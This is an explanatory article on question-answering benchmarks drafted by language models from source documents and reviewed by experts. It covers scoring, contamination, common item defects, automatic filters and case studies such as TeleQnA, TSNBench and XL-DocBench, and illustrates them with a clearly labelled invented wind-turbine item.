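# Question-answering benchmarks drafted by language models from source documents and checked by experts

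## What these benchmarks are and why they are built this way

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), compare its answers with the recorded ones, and report the share that match. Developers use these scores to judge whether a change improved a model, and users look at them when choosing between models. In the past few years, a new method has spread in which a language model drafts the questions and answers from documents. Specialists then discard or repair flawed drafts, and people check the answers before anyone uses them to score a model.

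### Items, answer keys and scores

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item consists of a question, its answer key (the answer that scoring treats as correct) and, in a multiple-choice test, the answer options. Here is an example from the manual of a fictional wind turbine. The nacelle is the housing at the top of the tower.

> *Invented source passage.* After an emergency stop, wait 20 minutes for the brake hydraulics to lose pressure before entering the nacelle of a K4 turbine. Do not enter while the gauge at the tower base reads above 5 bar. This manual replaces the 2019 edition, which gave a waiting time of 15 minutes.
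>
> *Invented item.* How long does the current manual tell a technician to wait after an emergency stop before entering the nacelle of a K4 turbine?
>
> A. 5 minutes
> B. 15 minutes
> C. 20 minutes
> D. 60 minutes
>
> *Answer key:* C

The source passage is the text on which the item is based, and anyone who doubts the answer key can check it against the passage. Options A, B and D are distractors, which are wrong answers meant to tempt test-takers. B is the best distractor because a model that has learned the old manual will choose it. The language model that drafts items is the generating model, and its drafts are candidates until they pass every check. A model that takes the finished test is a model under test.

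For N items, the usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = (number of items on which the model's answer matches the key) / N

Blind guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching is too strict for some answers. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a nuclear-engineering benchmark, accepts small numerical deviations in calculated answers and uses a language model to judge whether a short written answer means the same as the answer key.

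In either case, the score measures agreement with the answer key. *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023), a telecommunications benchmark, counts the questions on which a model chose "the option marked as correct in the dataset", so errors in the marking make the score wrong too.

### Who writes the questions

Experts are a natural choice to write benchmark questions because they know what matters in their field and which wrong answers would fool a half-informed person. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 questions from academics and other specialists, with several rounds of human review. According to *EternalMath* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed and the organisers offered a $500,000 prize pool, or $200 per question, not counting unpaid time. Few specialist fields can raise that much. Yuchi and colleagues describe an earlier expert-written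 benchmark in nuclear engineering that had 100 items.

Crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online, cost far less than experts. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used them to collect 107,785 questions for the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. They paid $9 an hour and asked for up to five questions in four minutes, or about 12 cents a question if a worker wrote all five. This works when the source is a Wikipedia paragraph that any careful reader can follow. Maatouk and colleagues judged it impractical for telecommunications standards, where even a team of experts could not cover all the subfields and convincing wrong answers are hard to invent.

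Having a language model write the questions alone is even cheaper, and fast. *OKBench* (2025) drafts multiple-choice questions from the previous 24 hours of news. One day's run of 2,350 questions cost $4.21 in model fees, including an automatic check. The same approach suits a company that wants to test an assistant on its private documents and has no record of what users ask. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) say companies commonly do this, and warn that the questions may be unrealistic (too full of technical terms, for instance) or all of one type.

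The hybrid method keeps the model's speed and some of the expert's judgement. Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *WeQA*, a benchmark on the environmental review of wind farms, that automatic drafting scales but makes errors, so people have to review both the questions and the answers. Human review has two parts. In expert filtering, a specialist accepts, revises or rejects each candidate based on its relevance, clarity and soundness. In answer review, a person checks that the answer key is correct and that no other answer is defensible. One reviewer often does both in a single sitting, though they require different skills.

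Freshness also matters, because models learn from huge collections of web text and published test questions end up in them, a problem known as contamination. Leaks can happen quickly. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that some of the 147 questions its team had put on the code-sharing site GitHub spread to other websites, where human test-takers could find the answers through a Google search. How much contamination inflates scores varies by benchmark. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, ten models averaged 85% on items that the audit found online and 75% on the others. On several of the other benchmarks, there was no gap or the models scored higher on the items not found online.

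Drafting questions with a model makes leaked ones easy to replace, though it doesn't prevent leaks. This is Zheng's (2026) argument for automated generation in *BenchBench*. Expert review slows replacement, so a hybrid benchmark loses part of this advantage. A new question about an old document is also only partly new, since the model being tested may have been trained on the document. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to check for this overlap too.

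### From school reading tests to TeleQnA

These benchmarks grew out of reading tests for children. Rajpurkar and colleagues trace them to 1999, when Hirschman and co-workers assembled 600 real comprehension questions for American third to sixth graders. MCTest followed in 2013 with 660 stories written by crowdworkers and four questions on each. Both datasets were too small to train the systems of the day. To get more questions, researchers generated them automatically by removing a name from a news summary and asking the system to restore it from the article, but these questions required less reasoning than they seemed to. For SQuAD in 2016, researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions at scale, and this was the standard method for some years. A 2021 survey, *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, counted 37 of 60 datasets made with crowdworkers. By then, some builders had begun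 to pay for better writers. *QuALITY* (2021) hired 22 freelancers, most with a background in literature or teaching, at an average of $21.05 an hour.

TeleQnA, released in October 2023, was an early benchmark in which a model wrote the questions and people checked them. Maatouk and colleagues, at Huawei, Khalifa University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), gathered about 25,000 pages of standards, research papers and technical vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drafted multiple-choice items from segments of the text, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 screened them. A telecommunications expert then reviewed each remaining item with access to the source text. A second human review removed near-duplicates and checked quality again, leaving 10,000 items. The researchers do not report how many drafts were removed at each step, so the experts' contribution cannot be measured.

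GPT-4 scored 75% on TeleQnA and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Thirty working professionals, answering ten questions each from memory, averaged 65%. GPT-4 did best on vocabulary (87%) and worst on detailed specifications (65%). GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile operators, quoted GPT-4's TeleQnA result when it launched its own collection of telecommunications benchmarks. Khalifa University's *6G RESEARCH CENTRE* page lists TeleQnA among the datasets in the second version of that collection.

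It is hard to say how common the method has become. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% used language models to generate at least some items, and 43.3% included handcrafted ones (a benchmark can do both). But their sample ends with 2024, and the 31.2% includes benchmarks whose generated items no expert checked. For 2025 and 2026 there are only individual examples, which come from very different fields. For *TSNBench*, an industrial networking benchmark, Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues (2026) drafted items from 83 research papers and had five specialists review them. Yuchi and colleagues worked from a nuclear-engineering textbook, combining generated questions with expert-written ones and the book's own exercises. *FDARxBench* (2026) covers drug regulation, with questions drawn from drug labels.

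The amount of human review varies a good deal among these benchmarks, even when experts are involved. Debnath's specialists judged every draft. In the drug-label project, three reviewers from the US Food and Drug Administration rated 50 generated questions, and a language model given the same instructions filtered questions at scale.

### Four ways an item can go wrong

The turbine item is sound as it stands, but it takes very little to spoil it.

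Suppose the generating model had taken the 15 minutes from the last sentence of the passage and marked B as the correct answer. The question would still read well, so a reviewer would catch the error only by checking the passage or already knowing the answer. If nobody caught it, the benchmark would penalize models that answer with the current rule and reward those that answer from the 2019 manual.

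If the question were instead "What must a technician do before entering the nacelle after an emergency stop?" and the options included both "wait 20 minutes" and "make sure the gauge reads no more than 5 bar", the item would have two defensible answers, because the passage supports each. A real example is a TeleQnA question about the energy advantages of a data centre on a high-altitude platform. The keyed answer is that it saves cooling energy and harvests solar energy. Another option is that it uses renewable energy and offsets carbon emissions, which Maatouk and colleagues concede is also an advantage, though a less exact one. They removed some such items and deliberately kept others to test whether models could distinguish degrees of correctness. That would be reasonable if the question asked for the best answer, but it does not. People write such items too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues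 inspected 192 of SQuAD's crowd-written questions, 6.1% had a disputed answer or no unique one.

The third defect is that a model can answer without the passage. For example, "Why does the technician wait for the brake hydraulics to lose pressure?" is easy to guess if the options are avoiding injury, letting paint dry, saving electricity and warming the gearbox. What counts as a defect here depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of reading, any item that a model can answer from memory is defective. TeleQnA measures what a model already knows and normally withholds the documents, so only items that someone ignorant of the field could guess are defective. Answering from knowledge and guessing from the options are easy to confuse. Balepur and colleagues found that models could answer 83% of one benchmark, TruthfulQA, from the options alone. In most of those cases the model had also inferred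 roughly what the question was, and after the researchers set these aside, only 6% of items looked like real giveaways.

Finally, the item could be "Which edition does the K4 manual replace?" The key, 2019, is correct and unique, and nobody could guess it with any confidence, but no technician needs to know it. Language models readily draft such questions because they treat every sentence in a passage as material for one. TeleQnA's reviewers were told to discard questions of purely local interest, such as those about the experimental results of one proposed algorithm. The strongest reason to pay specialists rather than careful general readers is that recognizing an irrelevant question requires knowing the work.

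### Validity is not difficulty

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A score on a thousand good items from the K4 manual could support the conclusion that a model knows the manual without supporting the conclusion that it can maintain a turbine. (A single item is valid, in a narrower sense, if it meets its stated specification and has a sound key.) In a study by Debnath and colleagues, 16 models scored between 67% and 95% on 939 expert-checked multiple-choice items. The researchers then had models calculate worst-case delays in example networks. For one of the two mechanisms they tested, the best model was off by 150 microseconds on average, in a field where tens of microseconds can break a design. The multiple-choice items may all be sound, but they do not show that a model can do an engineer's calculations.

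Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, distinguish between whether a test set covers the field and whether its questions resemble those that practitioners ask a model. This distinction applies to any test set, but their measurements do not transfer directly to document-based benchmarks because they studied chatbot prompts by school social workers, with no source documents to check against.

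Builders sometimes offer a benchmark's difficulty, meaning how often models fail, as proof of its quality. Meyur and colleagues took low scores on their wind-energy questions as a sign that the benchmark was robust and challenging. All three of their models scored close to zero on two question types, which could be because the questions are hard or because the answer keys are faulty. Balepur and colleagues did find lower scores on flawed questions, with their ten models averaging 75% on items with two or more writing flaws and 83% on the rest. They also examined MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. Accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as its makers intended, but the estimated share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. The exact sizes are uncertain because language models made those estimates and agree only moderately with human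 judges.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the hybrid method is a good trade-off depends on three questions. One is validity, or whether scores on the expert-checked benchmark measure what people think they measure.

Another reason to draft questions with language models is lower cost, though published figures tend to understate the full expense. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, reports a cost of $0.31 per accepted item, which covers model fees but not the work of the people who spot-checked the results. If sound items need hours of specialist time, the saving over writing them by hand could be small.

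A model that drafts a benchmark may favour topics and phrasings that suit it, and so gain an advantage when it is tested on that benchmark. This is called self-bias. Debnath and colleagues divided their drafting among three models from different companies for this reason. For TeleQnA, GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, and a second copy of it discarded those on which the two disagreed. GPT-3.5 then took the test. GPT-4 still scored seven or eight points higher, but the two scores don't show how large any advantage for GPT-3.5 was.

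## How a model drafts and screens questions from documents

Automatic drafting turns a set of documents into a screened set of candidate questions for people to review. *YourBench* (2025) presents an open-source program for the whole process. It parses the documents, splits them into passages, prompts several language models to write questions and answers, and discards drafts that fail its checks. Human review is optional, so the program shows what automatic drafting and screening can achieve alone. Its developers had twenty trained annotators rate 2,000 of the resulting questions, and the annotators judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. They did not judge whether the questions would matter to people who work in the field.

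### Preparing the documents

The source documents determine what the benchmark can test, and their date affects how much a model can answer from memory. For its experiments, *YourBench* collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, too late for the models of the time to have trained on them. This protection weakens as newer models train on later text.

Many professional documents are PDFs, and programs that extract text from PDFs often scramble tables. *YourBench* converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into plain text with marked headings and tables, and a vision model adds a description of each image. If the conversion puts a number in the wrong column, the generating model will copy the error into the answer key, and a filter that checks the key against the converted text won't catch it. *pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only documents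 that exist both as a PDF and in a cleaner format, such as the LaTeX source of a research article or the web version of an annual report. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drafts the questions from the cleaner file, and the models being tested get the PDF.

The next step is to split each document into passages, because language models tend to overlook details in long texts. *YourBench* turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. For two neighbouring sentences with embeddings a and b, it calculates

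similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common. Once a passage has reached a minimum length, the program ends it if the similarity to the next sentence falls below a threshold, or if that sentence would push the passage over a maximum length.

A cut could easily fall just before the last sentence of the turbine passage, because that sentence, about the 2019 edition and its 15-minute rule, concerns the manual's history more than the brake hydraulics. A model given only the text after the cut might draft a question about the 15 minutes without access to the current rule. To reduce this risk, the program also gives the generating model a summary of the whole document. The summary is usually three to five sentences long, which is enough to convey the topic of a long manual but probably not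 to include a waiting time.

For questions that should require information from several places, *YourBench* joins passages picked at random from the same document. Schimanski and colleagues pick one paragraph at random and add others, for a total of 5 to 15, either from the text around it or from a group of paragraphs with similar embeddings. Their paragraphs are more likely to be related to one another than those in *YourBench*.

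### Choosing what to ask about

The simplest approach is to give the model the same instructions with every document. Filice and colleagues tried this on research papers about COVID-19 and other infections, and got long, detailed questions. One asked both how people catch hantavirus and which activities raise the risk. Experts wrote shorter questions about the same collection, such as "What is RANBP2?" Better instructions could shorten the model's questions, but using them unchanged for every document would still tend to produce questions of the same kind.

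The researchers' tool, DataMorgana, therefore varies the instructions. The user sets up several lists of categories, such as factual or open-ended, concise or wordy, and novice or expert, and gives each category a probability. For each new question, the tool picks a document at random, draws one category from every list and puts them all into the prompt. A company that expects mostly short factual questions from beginners can set the probabilities to match. However, DataMorgana's questions on the medical papers scored lower than the fixed prompt's when a language model rated whether the source document could answer them, averaging 0.89 against 0.98. Filice and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompt does better because it leaves the model free to write whatever questions suit the document.

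A model that has just read a passage also tends to ask about what the passage says, whereas people usually ask because they don't know the answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR Pixel*, try to imitate the way people ask for a benchmark on scientific papers. A model first extracts individual findings from the full paper, such as a trend in a figure, and adds them to the abstract. It writes a question from this enriched abstract alone, then searches the paper for the evidence and a short answer. After four automatic checks, experts still rewrite the questions to sound more natural, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

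### Drafting the question, the key and the wrong options

*YourBench* prompts a model to write questions and answers from a passage. For each question, the model must also give its reasoning, a question type, a difficulty from 1 to 10 and word-for-word quotations that support the answer. It is instructed to ignore advertisements and navigation menus, to write nothing if the passage has no useful content, and never to use phrases such as "according to the document". The prompt doesn't set a number of questions, so the model can write more about passages with more useful content. *YourBench* gives the same passage to several models from different companies and pools their drafts.

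Multiple-choice items need wrong options too. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, built theirs from news articles in short steps, using a small OpenAI model for drafting and another for checking. Applied to the turbine manual, their procedure would go like this:

1. Extract one self-contained fact: after an emergency stop, technicians must wait 20 minutes before entering the nacelle of a K4 turbine.
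2. Paraphrase it, so that the question doesn't simply repeat the manual's wording.
3. Pick a keyword from the paraphrase as the answer key: 20 minutes.
4. Write the question to which that keyword is the answer.
5. Write all three wrong options together.

Because the key comes first and the model builds the question around it, the model has less room to drift from the source. The wrong options are the weak point. For some items, *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), a wine benchmark, takes wrong answers from real entities in the same category that people could confuse with the right one. The 15-minute option in the turbine item works similarly.

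### Checking the form and removing duplicates

Draft questions often refer to a text that the person answering cannot see. *SPARK* (2026) describes a simple filter that discards any question matching one of 21 text patterns, such as "the paper", "the passage" and "provided context". The filter takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses questions that depend on the source without using any of the listed phrases.

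Schimanski and colleagues have a language model check the form instead. It rejects questions with vague references ("the table above"), questions with no fixed answer ("name some of the criteria") and answers of the wrong type, such as a sentence where the instructions required yes or no. The model is strict enough that it rejected a question about the number of employees in 2024 "according to the Employees table", presumably because a long report might contain several such tables. Losing a few good questions this way matters little to a builder with thousands of drafts.

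Other flaws are visible only across the whole set. If the generating model usually puts the right answer in position C, or makes it longer than the others, a model under test can score well by following the pattern. Khudov tests statistically for both patterns, and also rejects any question in which the longest stretch of text shared with the source exceeds 65%.

When several models draft from overlapping passages, they will write many of the same questions. *YourBench* compares the embeddings of the questions, groups those with a similarity above 0.9 and keeps one from each group. Questions kept from larger groups count for more in the final score, so ten versions of the waiting-time question would become one question with ten times the normal weight. The developers treat group size as a sign of a topic's importance, but it may only show which topics language models tend to write questions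 about.

### Does the passage support the key?

The most basic check on an answer key is whether the quotation behind it exists, since language models sometimes invent quotations. For each quotation q, *YourBench* finds the stretch s of the passage that fits it best and calculates

match(q) = 2 × M(q, s) / (|q| + |s|)

where M is the length of the matching text and |q| and |s| are the lengths of the two strings. A word-for-word quotation scores 1. The program averages the scores of all the quotations for an item and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85. Because it uses an average, two perfect quotations can carry a bad one: scores of 1, 1 and 0.6 average 0.87.

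A larger weakness is that the check only matches the quotation to the source text and does not test whether it supports the answer. The annotators rejected two candidates whose quotations were genuine and would therefore pass such a check. One, drafted from a news report about a bill to loosen daycare rules, asked how a child's death had influenced testimony at a committee hearing. The drafted answer said that the death had strengthened the opposition and moved the committee, but the quotation only described how the mother heard the news, and according to the report the committee passed the bill. The other candidate correctly answered that a woman had four children, but its quotation came from the sentence after the one stating this and did not mention the children.

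To catch such cases, another model has to read the passage and judge the answer. Schimanski and colleagues do this twice. For what they call internal validity, they give GPT-4.1-mini the paragraphs behind the question and have it rate how faithfully the answer follows from them. For external validity, they add the five paragraphs from the rest of the document that are most similar to the question and have the model rate the answer again. They include the second check because a document can contradict itself or qualify a rule many pages later. If a later chapter of the turbine manual required 40 minutes in freezing weather, the answer of 20 minutes would pass the first check but might fail the second. The researchers acknowledge that five paragraphs only approximate the whole document.

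To find questions with a second correct option, Pathirage and Srijomkwan have a model rate each option separately from 0 to 10, and keep a question only if the intended answer leads by at least 2 points. If the model only picked the best answer, it could pick the intended one without showing that another option was nearly as good. Khudov adds a wine-specific rule that flags questions whose answer is a region when the grape in the question grows in many countries. A general model might miss that kind of ambiguity, but writing the rule requires knowledge of wine.

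### The closed-book filter

The closed-book filter removes questions that a model can answer from memory. Builders give each question to one or more models without the source and discard it if they answer correctly. The exact rule varies. *RECON* (2026) describes using three models, which could decline to answer if unsure. It removed questions that at least two models answered correctly, which were 190 of 1,604 (11.8%). *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports dropping a multiple-choice question if two models both answer it correctly.

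Good questions are less likely to be lost to lucky guesses if the filter discards a question only when more than one model answers it correctly. With four options, a filter based on one attempt could discard a quarter of the questions that no model can answer from memory. Two independent guesses would both be right only one time in sixteen, but in practice models favor the same options, so their guesses are not fully independent.

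Another version asks a model whether a question could be answered without the source, instead of having it try to answer. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark on documents of up to 2,303 pages, uses a model judge for this, and the check rejects more candidates than any of its other filters. Such judgements can be far from a person's. On a sample of Khudov's wine questions, three models rated about 83% as answerable from general knowledge, while a human reviewer solved only about 12%. Khudov concludes that the models overestimate how much is common knowledge. But the models he tested later scored about 33 percentage points higher on the questions that the three models had flagged as answerable, so the flags picked out questions that are easier for models. He kept the flagged questions, which makes sense for a benchmark of wine knowledge.

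The filter also changes what the benchmark covers by removing questions the filtering models can already answer, which usually include those about the best-known facts in a field. This can put those models at a disadvantage on the finished benchmark.

### Filtering for difficulty

The difficulty filter in pdfQA removes questions whose answers are easy to look up in the source document. Schimanski and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the question and the entire clean document, and drop the question if another model judges the answer fully correct. Because the small model has the document in front of it, this filter cannot test whether the question needs the document.

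Of 7,655 drafts, 1,565 failed the checks on form and validity. The difficulty filter then removed 4,108 of the remaining 6,090, leaving 1,982. Two annotators checked 200 of these by hand and found 88% entirely correct.

The order of these steps helps to explain the other 12%. If a key is wrong, a model that reads the document correctly will disagree with it, and the filter will count the item as difficult and keep it. If all 4,108 easy items were sound, the faulty 12% of the 1,982 items it kept, about 240, would be 4% of the 6,090 items that went into the filter. The filter would then have tripled the error rate by removing only sound items. The true increase could be smaller, since some of the easy items were probably faulty too. The researchers did the hand check because they were worried about this effect.

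Khudov found a similar pattern. All 16 model configurations he tested missed the same 97 questions. He audited these and found that more than half, 54, were defective, with wrong answer keys, duplicate options or options that were all correct. He dropped another 9 as borderline and kept 34 as truly hard.

### A difficulty loop: CombustionQA

A builder can ask the generating model to make easy questions harder instead of discarding them. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this for CombustionQA, a benchmark on the science of burning fuels, in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*. They started with 2,982 information-rich passages from research articles and reports. For each passage, a drafting system wrote a question, an answer, an explanation and a list of the sentences that supported the answer.

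OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to answer each question without the source. If it succeeded, the generating model was prompted for a harder version, and GPT-5 tried again. Passages that had not produced a hard enough question after five rounds were discarded, which removed 1,822 passages, or 61% of the total.

This loop selects for wrong answer keys as much as hard questions, because GPT-5 is marked as failing on both. The second check is meant to separate them. The researchers gave GPT-5 each surviving question again, this time with the cited sentences. If it still could not produce the expected answer, they took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous or the information insufficient, and discarded it. This step removed 347 questions. People then reviewed the remaining 813 by hand and removed 377 more, for reasons such as missing information or answers that change over time, leaving 436.

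| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Passages at the start | | 2,982 |
| GPT-5 still answers without the source after five rounds | 1,822 | 1,160 |
| GPT-5 fails even with the cited sentences | 347 | 813 |
| Manual curation | 377 | 436 |

In the last step, people rejected 46% of the 813 questions, all of which had passed both automatic checks. This makes sense because the checks can pass a question that omits necessary information. An engineer cannot answer a question about flame speed that leaves out the pressure, but GPT-5 can still find the number in the answer key when given the right sentence. Yang and colleagues do not say who curated the questions or how many of the rejected ones had wrong keys.

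On the finished benchmark, the tested models averaged about 23% without any source and 87% with the cited sentences. The researchers take this gap as proof that the questions are hard but answerable. The gap was partly built in, because they had selected questions that GPT-5 missed without the source and answered correctly with it. The 23% also doesn't measure how much combustion science the models know, because the loop had already removed the passages on which GPT-5 knew the answers, which were most of them.

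### Questions that need several passages

A question drafted from several passages may need only one of them. *YourBench* contains an unintended example, a question that the program labels as requiring several passages. It asks when the US Senate would take up a procedural step for five nominees and which posts they were nominated for. A single sentence in the source contains the date, the names and the posts. The annotators rightly called the question valid, but it doesn't test whether a model can combine information from several passages.

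The leave-one-out test is a way to screen for this. Take away each passage in turn and see whether the question can still be answered. *XL-DocBench* states it formally. Let U be the set of chapters or sections from which the model drafted question q, and let C(X) be the content of any set X of them. The question passes if

for every u in U, q is not answerable from C(U \ {u})

where U \ {u} means all the selected parts except u. A model judges each of these reduced versions.

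Suppose one chapter of the turbine manual gives the 20-minute wait and another doubles it below −10°C. The question "How long must a technician wait at −20°C?" passes the test. Without the first chapter there is no figure to double, and without the second the answer would wrongly appear to be 20 minutes. Now suppose one line of a table in an appendix gives the waiting time at −20°C. That line alone answers the question, but the test would not detect this because the appendix was never in U.

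The developers say that the test does not prove that the final set of evidence is as small as it could be, or identify the pages that contain the evidence. One reason is that the test uses summaries of chapters and sections. A judge may decide that a question is unanswerable because the summary left out a detail in the full chapter. The generating model also rewrites the question after the test, as it sees more of the text, and the new wording may need less evidence.

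Specialists read the full documents and marked the pages needed to answer each of the 1,519 released items. A single page was enough for 416 of them (27%). The specialists marked an average of 2.3 pages per item, while the automatic stage had listed 9.1. The test is therefore useful for discarding obvious single-section questions, but the claim that an item needs several pages has to be based on the human check.

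### The turbine item after filtering

The four defects described earlier would produce very different results in these filters. The table adds a fifth case, in which the item matches the manual but the manufacturer has since raised the waiting time to 30 minutes in a separate bulletin.

| Version of the turbine item | Filter that could catch it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The key says 15 minutes | A model compares the key with the passage | Discarded if the model reads carefully |
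| Waiting and checking the gauge are both correct options | A model rates each option separately | Discarded if the ratings are within 2 points |
| Anyone can guess why technicians wait | Closed-book filter | Discarded |
| The question asks which edition the manual replaces | None | Kept |
| A later bulletin has changed the rule | None | Kept |

The 15-minute key passes the quotation check because the passage contains the words "a waiting time of 15 minutes". A difficulty filter also classifies the item as hard, as it would with any wrong key. That leaves only the model that compares the key with the passage to catch the error. The item with two correct options is even less likely to be caught. If the checking model scores waiting at 10 and the gauge at 7, the item stays, although a technician who ignored the gauge would be breaking the rules.

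The question about the edition does well at every stage because its quotation is exact, no other option is correct, and a model that has never seen the manual can only guess. The closed-book filter and the difficulty loop may favour such questions, because asking about something more obscure is an easy way to make a question harder for a model. A relevance filter would not necessarily reject it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan required a relevance rating of at least 8 out of 10, and 190 of their 200 news questions got a 10. Their filter measured whether a question was relevant to the fact behind it, and the edition question is perfectly relevant to the sentence it came from. The expert reviewer has to reject it, and may also know that the bulletin exists.

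## What builders report about expert filtering and answer review

After the automatic filters, people decide which candidates to keep. Many builders report the number of drafts, the number kept and some description of the reviewers. These reports are the most common evidence about expert review. They show how much the experts removed or repaired, but builders compile them to document a dataset, and few designed them to test the review itself.

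### TSNBench: five specialists with written rules

Debnath and colleagues built TSNBench to test knowledge of time-sensitive networking, a family of standards for Ethernet networks that must deliver data within a guaranteed time, such as those in cars and aircraft. They started from 83 open-access papers published or accepted by journals or conferences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 extracted technical terms and definitions, which specialists checked. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B drafted the multiple-choice questions. The researchers assigned each paper to only one of these models, taking the models in turn.

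The result was 1,326 drafts. Three of the reviewers were senior professors, each with over 15 years in research, and the other two were postdoctoral researchers with over eight. They could accept a draft, revise it, reject it or mark it as doubtful. To accept one, a reviewer had to find it technically correct and clear without the paper, with unambiguous options, a sound explanation and the right answer marked. The written rules gave six grounds for rejection:

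- incorrect or misleading content
- construction too poor to repair
- no relevance to time-sensitive networking
- incomplete information
- too much dependence on one paper
- duplication of another question

The specialists removed 387 drafts (29%) and revised 185, which left 939 for release. If all the revised questions are in the released set, the specialists accepted 754 drafts (57%) as written. Stronger models might do better than GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which date from 2024.

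Under the rules, a reviewer who marked a draft as doubtful went back to the source paper and judged it again. If doubts remained, another expert joined the decision, and the team discarded questions the reviewers could not agree on. The rules did not require anyone to open the paper for other drafts. A specialist's memory is usually good enough for the basic facts of a field, but it can be wrong about points that have changed. An experienced technician who learned the 15-minute rule from the 2019 turbine manual could accept an item with that answer key without doubting it.

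The reviewers also agreed to avoid tricky questions and to prefer clarity over complexity. One released question is what "TAS" stands for in this kind of network (a time-aware shaper, which opens and closes transmission queues on a schedule). About 29% of the released questions cover general background of this sort. This policy is the opposite of the difficulty filters described earlier. It avoids their tendency to select questions with wrong answer keys, but it makes the test easy.

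### High scores and failed calculations

Eleven of the 16 models that Debnath and colleagues tested scored above 90% on these items. The lowest score, 67%, came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The researchers acknowledge that the questions no longer separate the strongest models well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored highest, missed about 44 of the 939 items, and some of those misses could be due to errors in the answer keys.

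The models did much worse on the delay calculations mentioned earlier. The researchers described 100 example networks for each of two mechanisms and asked for the longest time that each stream of data could take to arrive. One mechanism, the credit-based shaper, limits how much of a link a class of traffic can use, and the calculation takes several steps. The other, cyclic queuing and forwarding, moves data from switch to switch in fixed time slots, so a single formula is enough:

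longest delay = start offset + (number of switches + 1) × slot length + fixed network delays

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by an average of 293 microseconds on the credit-based shaper. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored six points lower on the multiple-choice items, was off by 301. GPT-5 had almost the same multiple-choice score as Claude, but its average error was about half as large. GPT-5 still came within 50 microseconds of the correct value for only 39% of the data streams, and no other model did so for more than 22%.

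The researchers then put the equations in the prompt. On cyclic queuing, the simpler mechanism, the error fell for nine of ten models, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 got every delay right. On the credit-based shaper, the error fell for only two of nine. Much of the problem on cyclic queuing was therefore that models did not recall or apply one short formula. Several of these models had scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about the same field. Those questions did not reveal this gap because, as Debnath and colleagues explain, they cover basic understanding and leave out the mathematics.

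Expert review could not have fixed this, because the specialists judged drafts one at a time and could accept only questions that a model had written.

Debnath and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice benchmarks substantially overestimate what models can do in safety-critical fields. Their results support a narrower claim, because the two tests differ in format as well as subject. Some failures also had little to do with networking. When the researchers asked for plain text instead of a structured data format, GPT-4o mini's average error on the credit-based shaper became 316 times as large. Format doesn't explain all the errors, though, since GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly stable across formats and still made large ones. A score of 95% on TSNBench's multiple-choice items is reasonable evidence that a model knows the field's vocabulary and main ideas, but poor evidence that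 it can check whether a network will meet its deadlines.

### XL-DocBench: reviewers who mark the evidence

*XL-DocBench* made it much harder to approve an item from memory by giving 194 specialists the full documents and having them answer each question again, mark the supporting pages and record the supporting quotations. The specialists also checked for ambiguity and missing support, and they repaired answers that were in the wrong format if the evidence was clear. The benchmark excludes any item that lacked clear quotations or a scoring rule.

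Of 3,550 drafts, 2,104 (59.3%) passed this stage. The developers then removed 585 they considered too easy and released 1,519, or 43% of the drafts. They do not explain how they judged whether an item was too easy. If they tested whether a model answered correctly, this step would have kept any items with wrong answer keys that the specialists had missed, as the difficulty filter in pdfQA probably did.

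The 59.3% is also hard to interpret. The developers describe it as the share of drafts that passed expert verification, but they ran automatic filters before and after the experts' work and do not report how many drafts each filter removed. The experts may therefore have seen far fewer than 3,550 drafts. If the earlier filters had removed 1,000, for example, the experts would have passed 2,104 of 2,550, or about 83%.

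Specialists marked the pages that make each answer verifiable, which reduced the average number of evidence pages per item from 9.13 to 2.30 and the highest count for any one item from 45 to 24. Much of the difference probably comes from how the automatic stage worked. It first selected whole chapters and sections, and a later prompt told the model to split each question into supporting points, each preferably from a different page. A model with those instructions will tend to list pages that only give background or repeat a fact.

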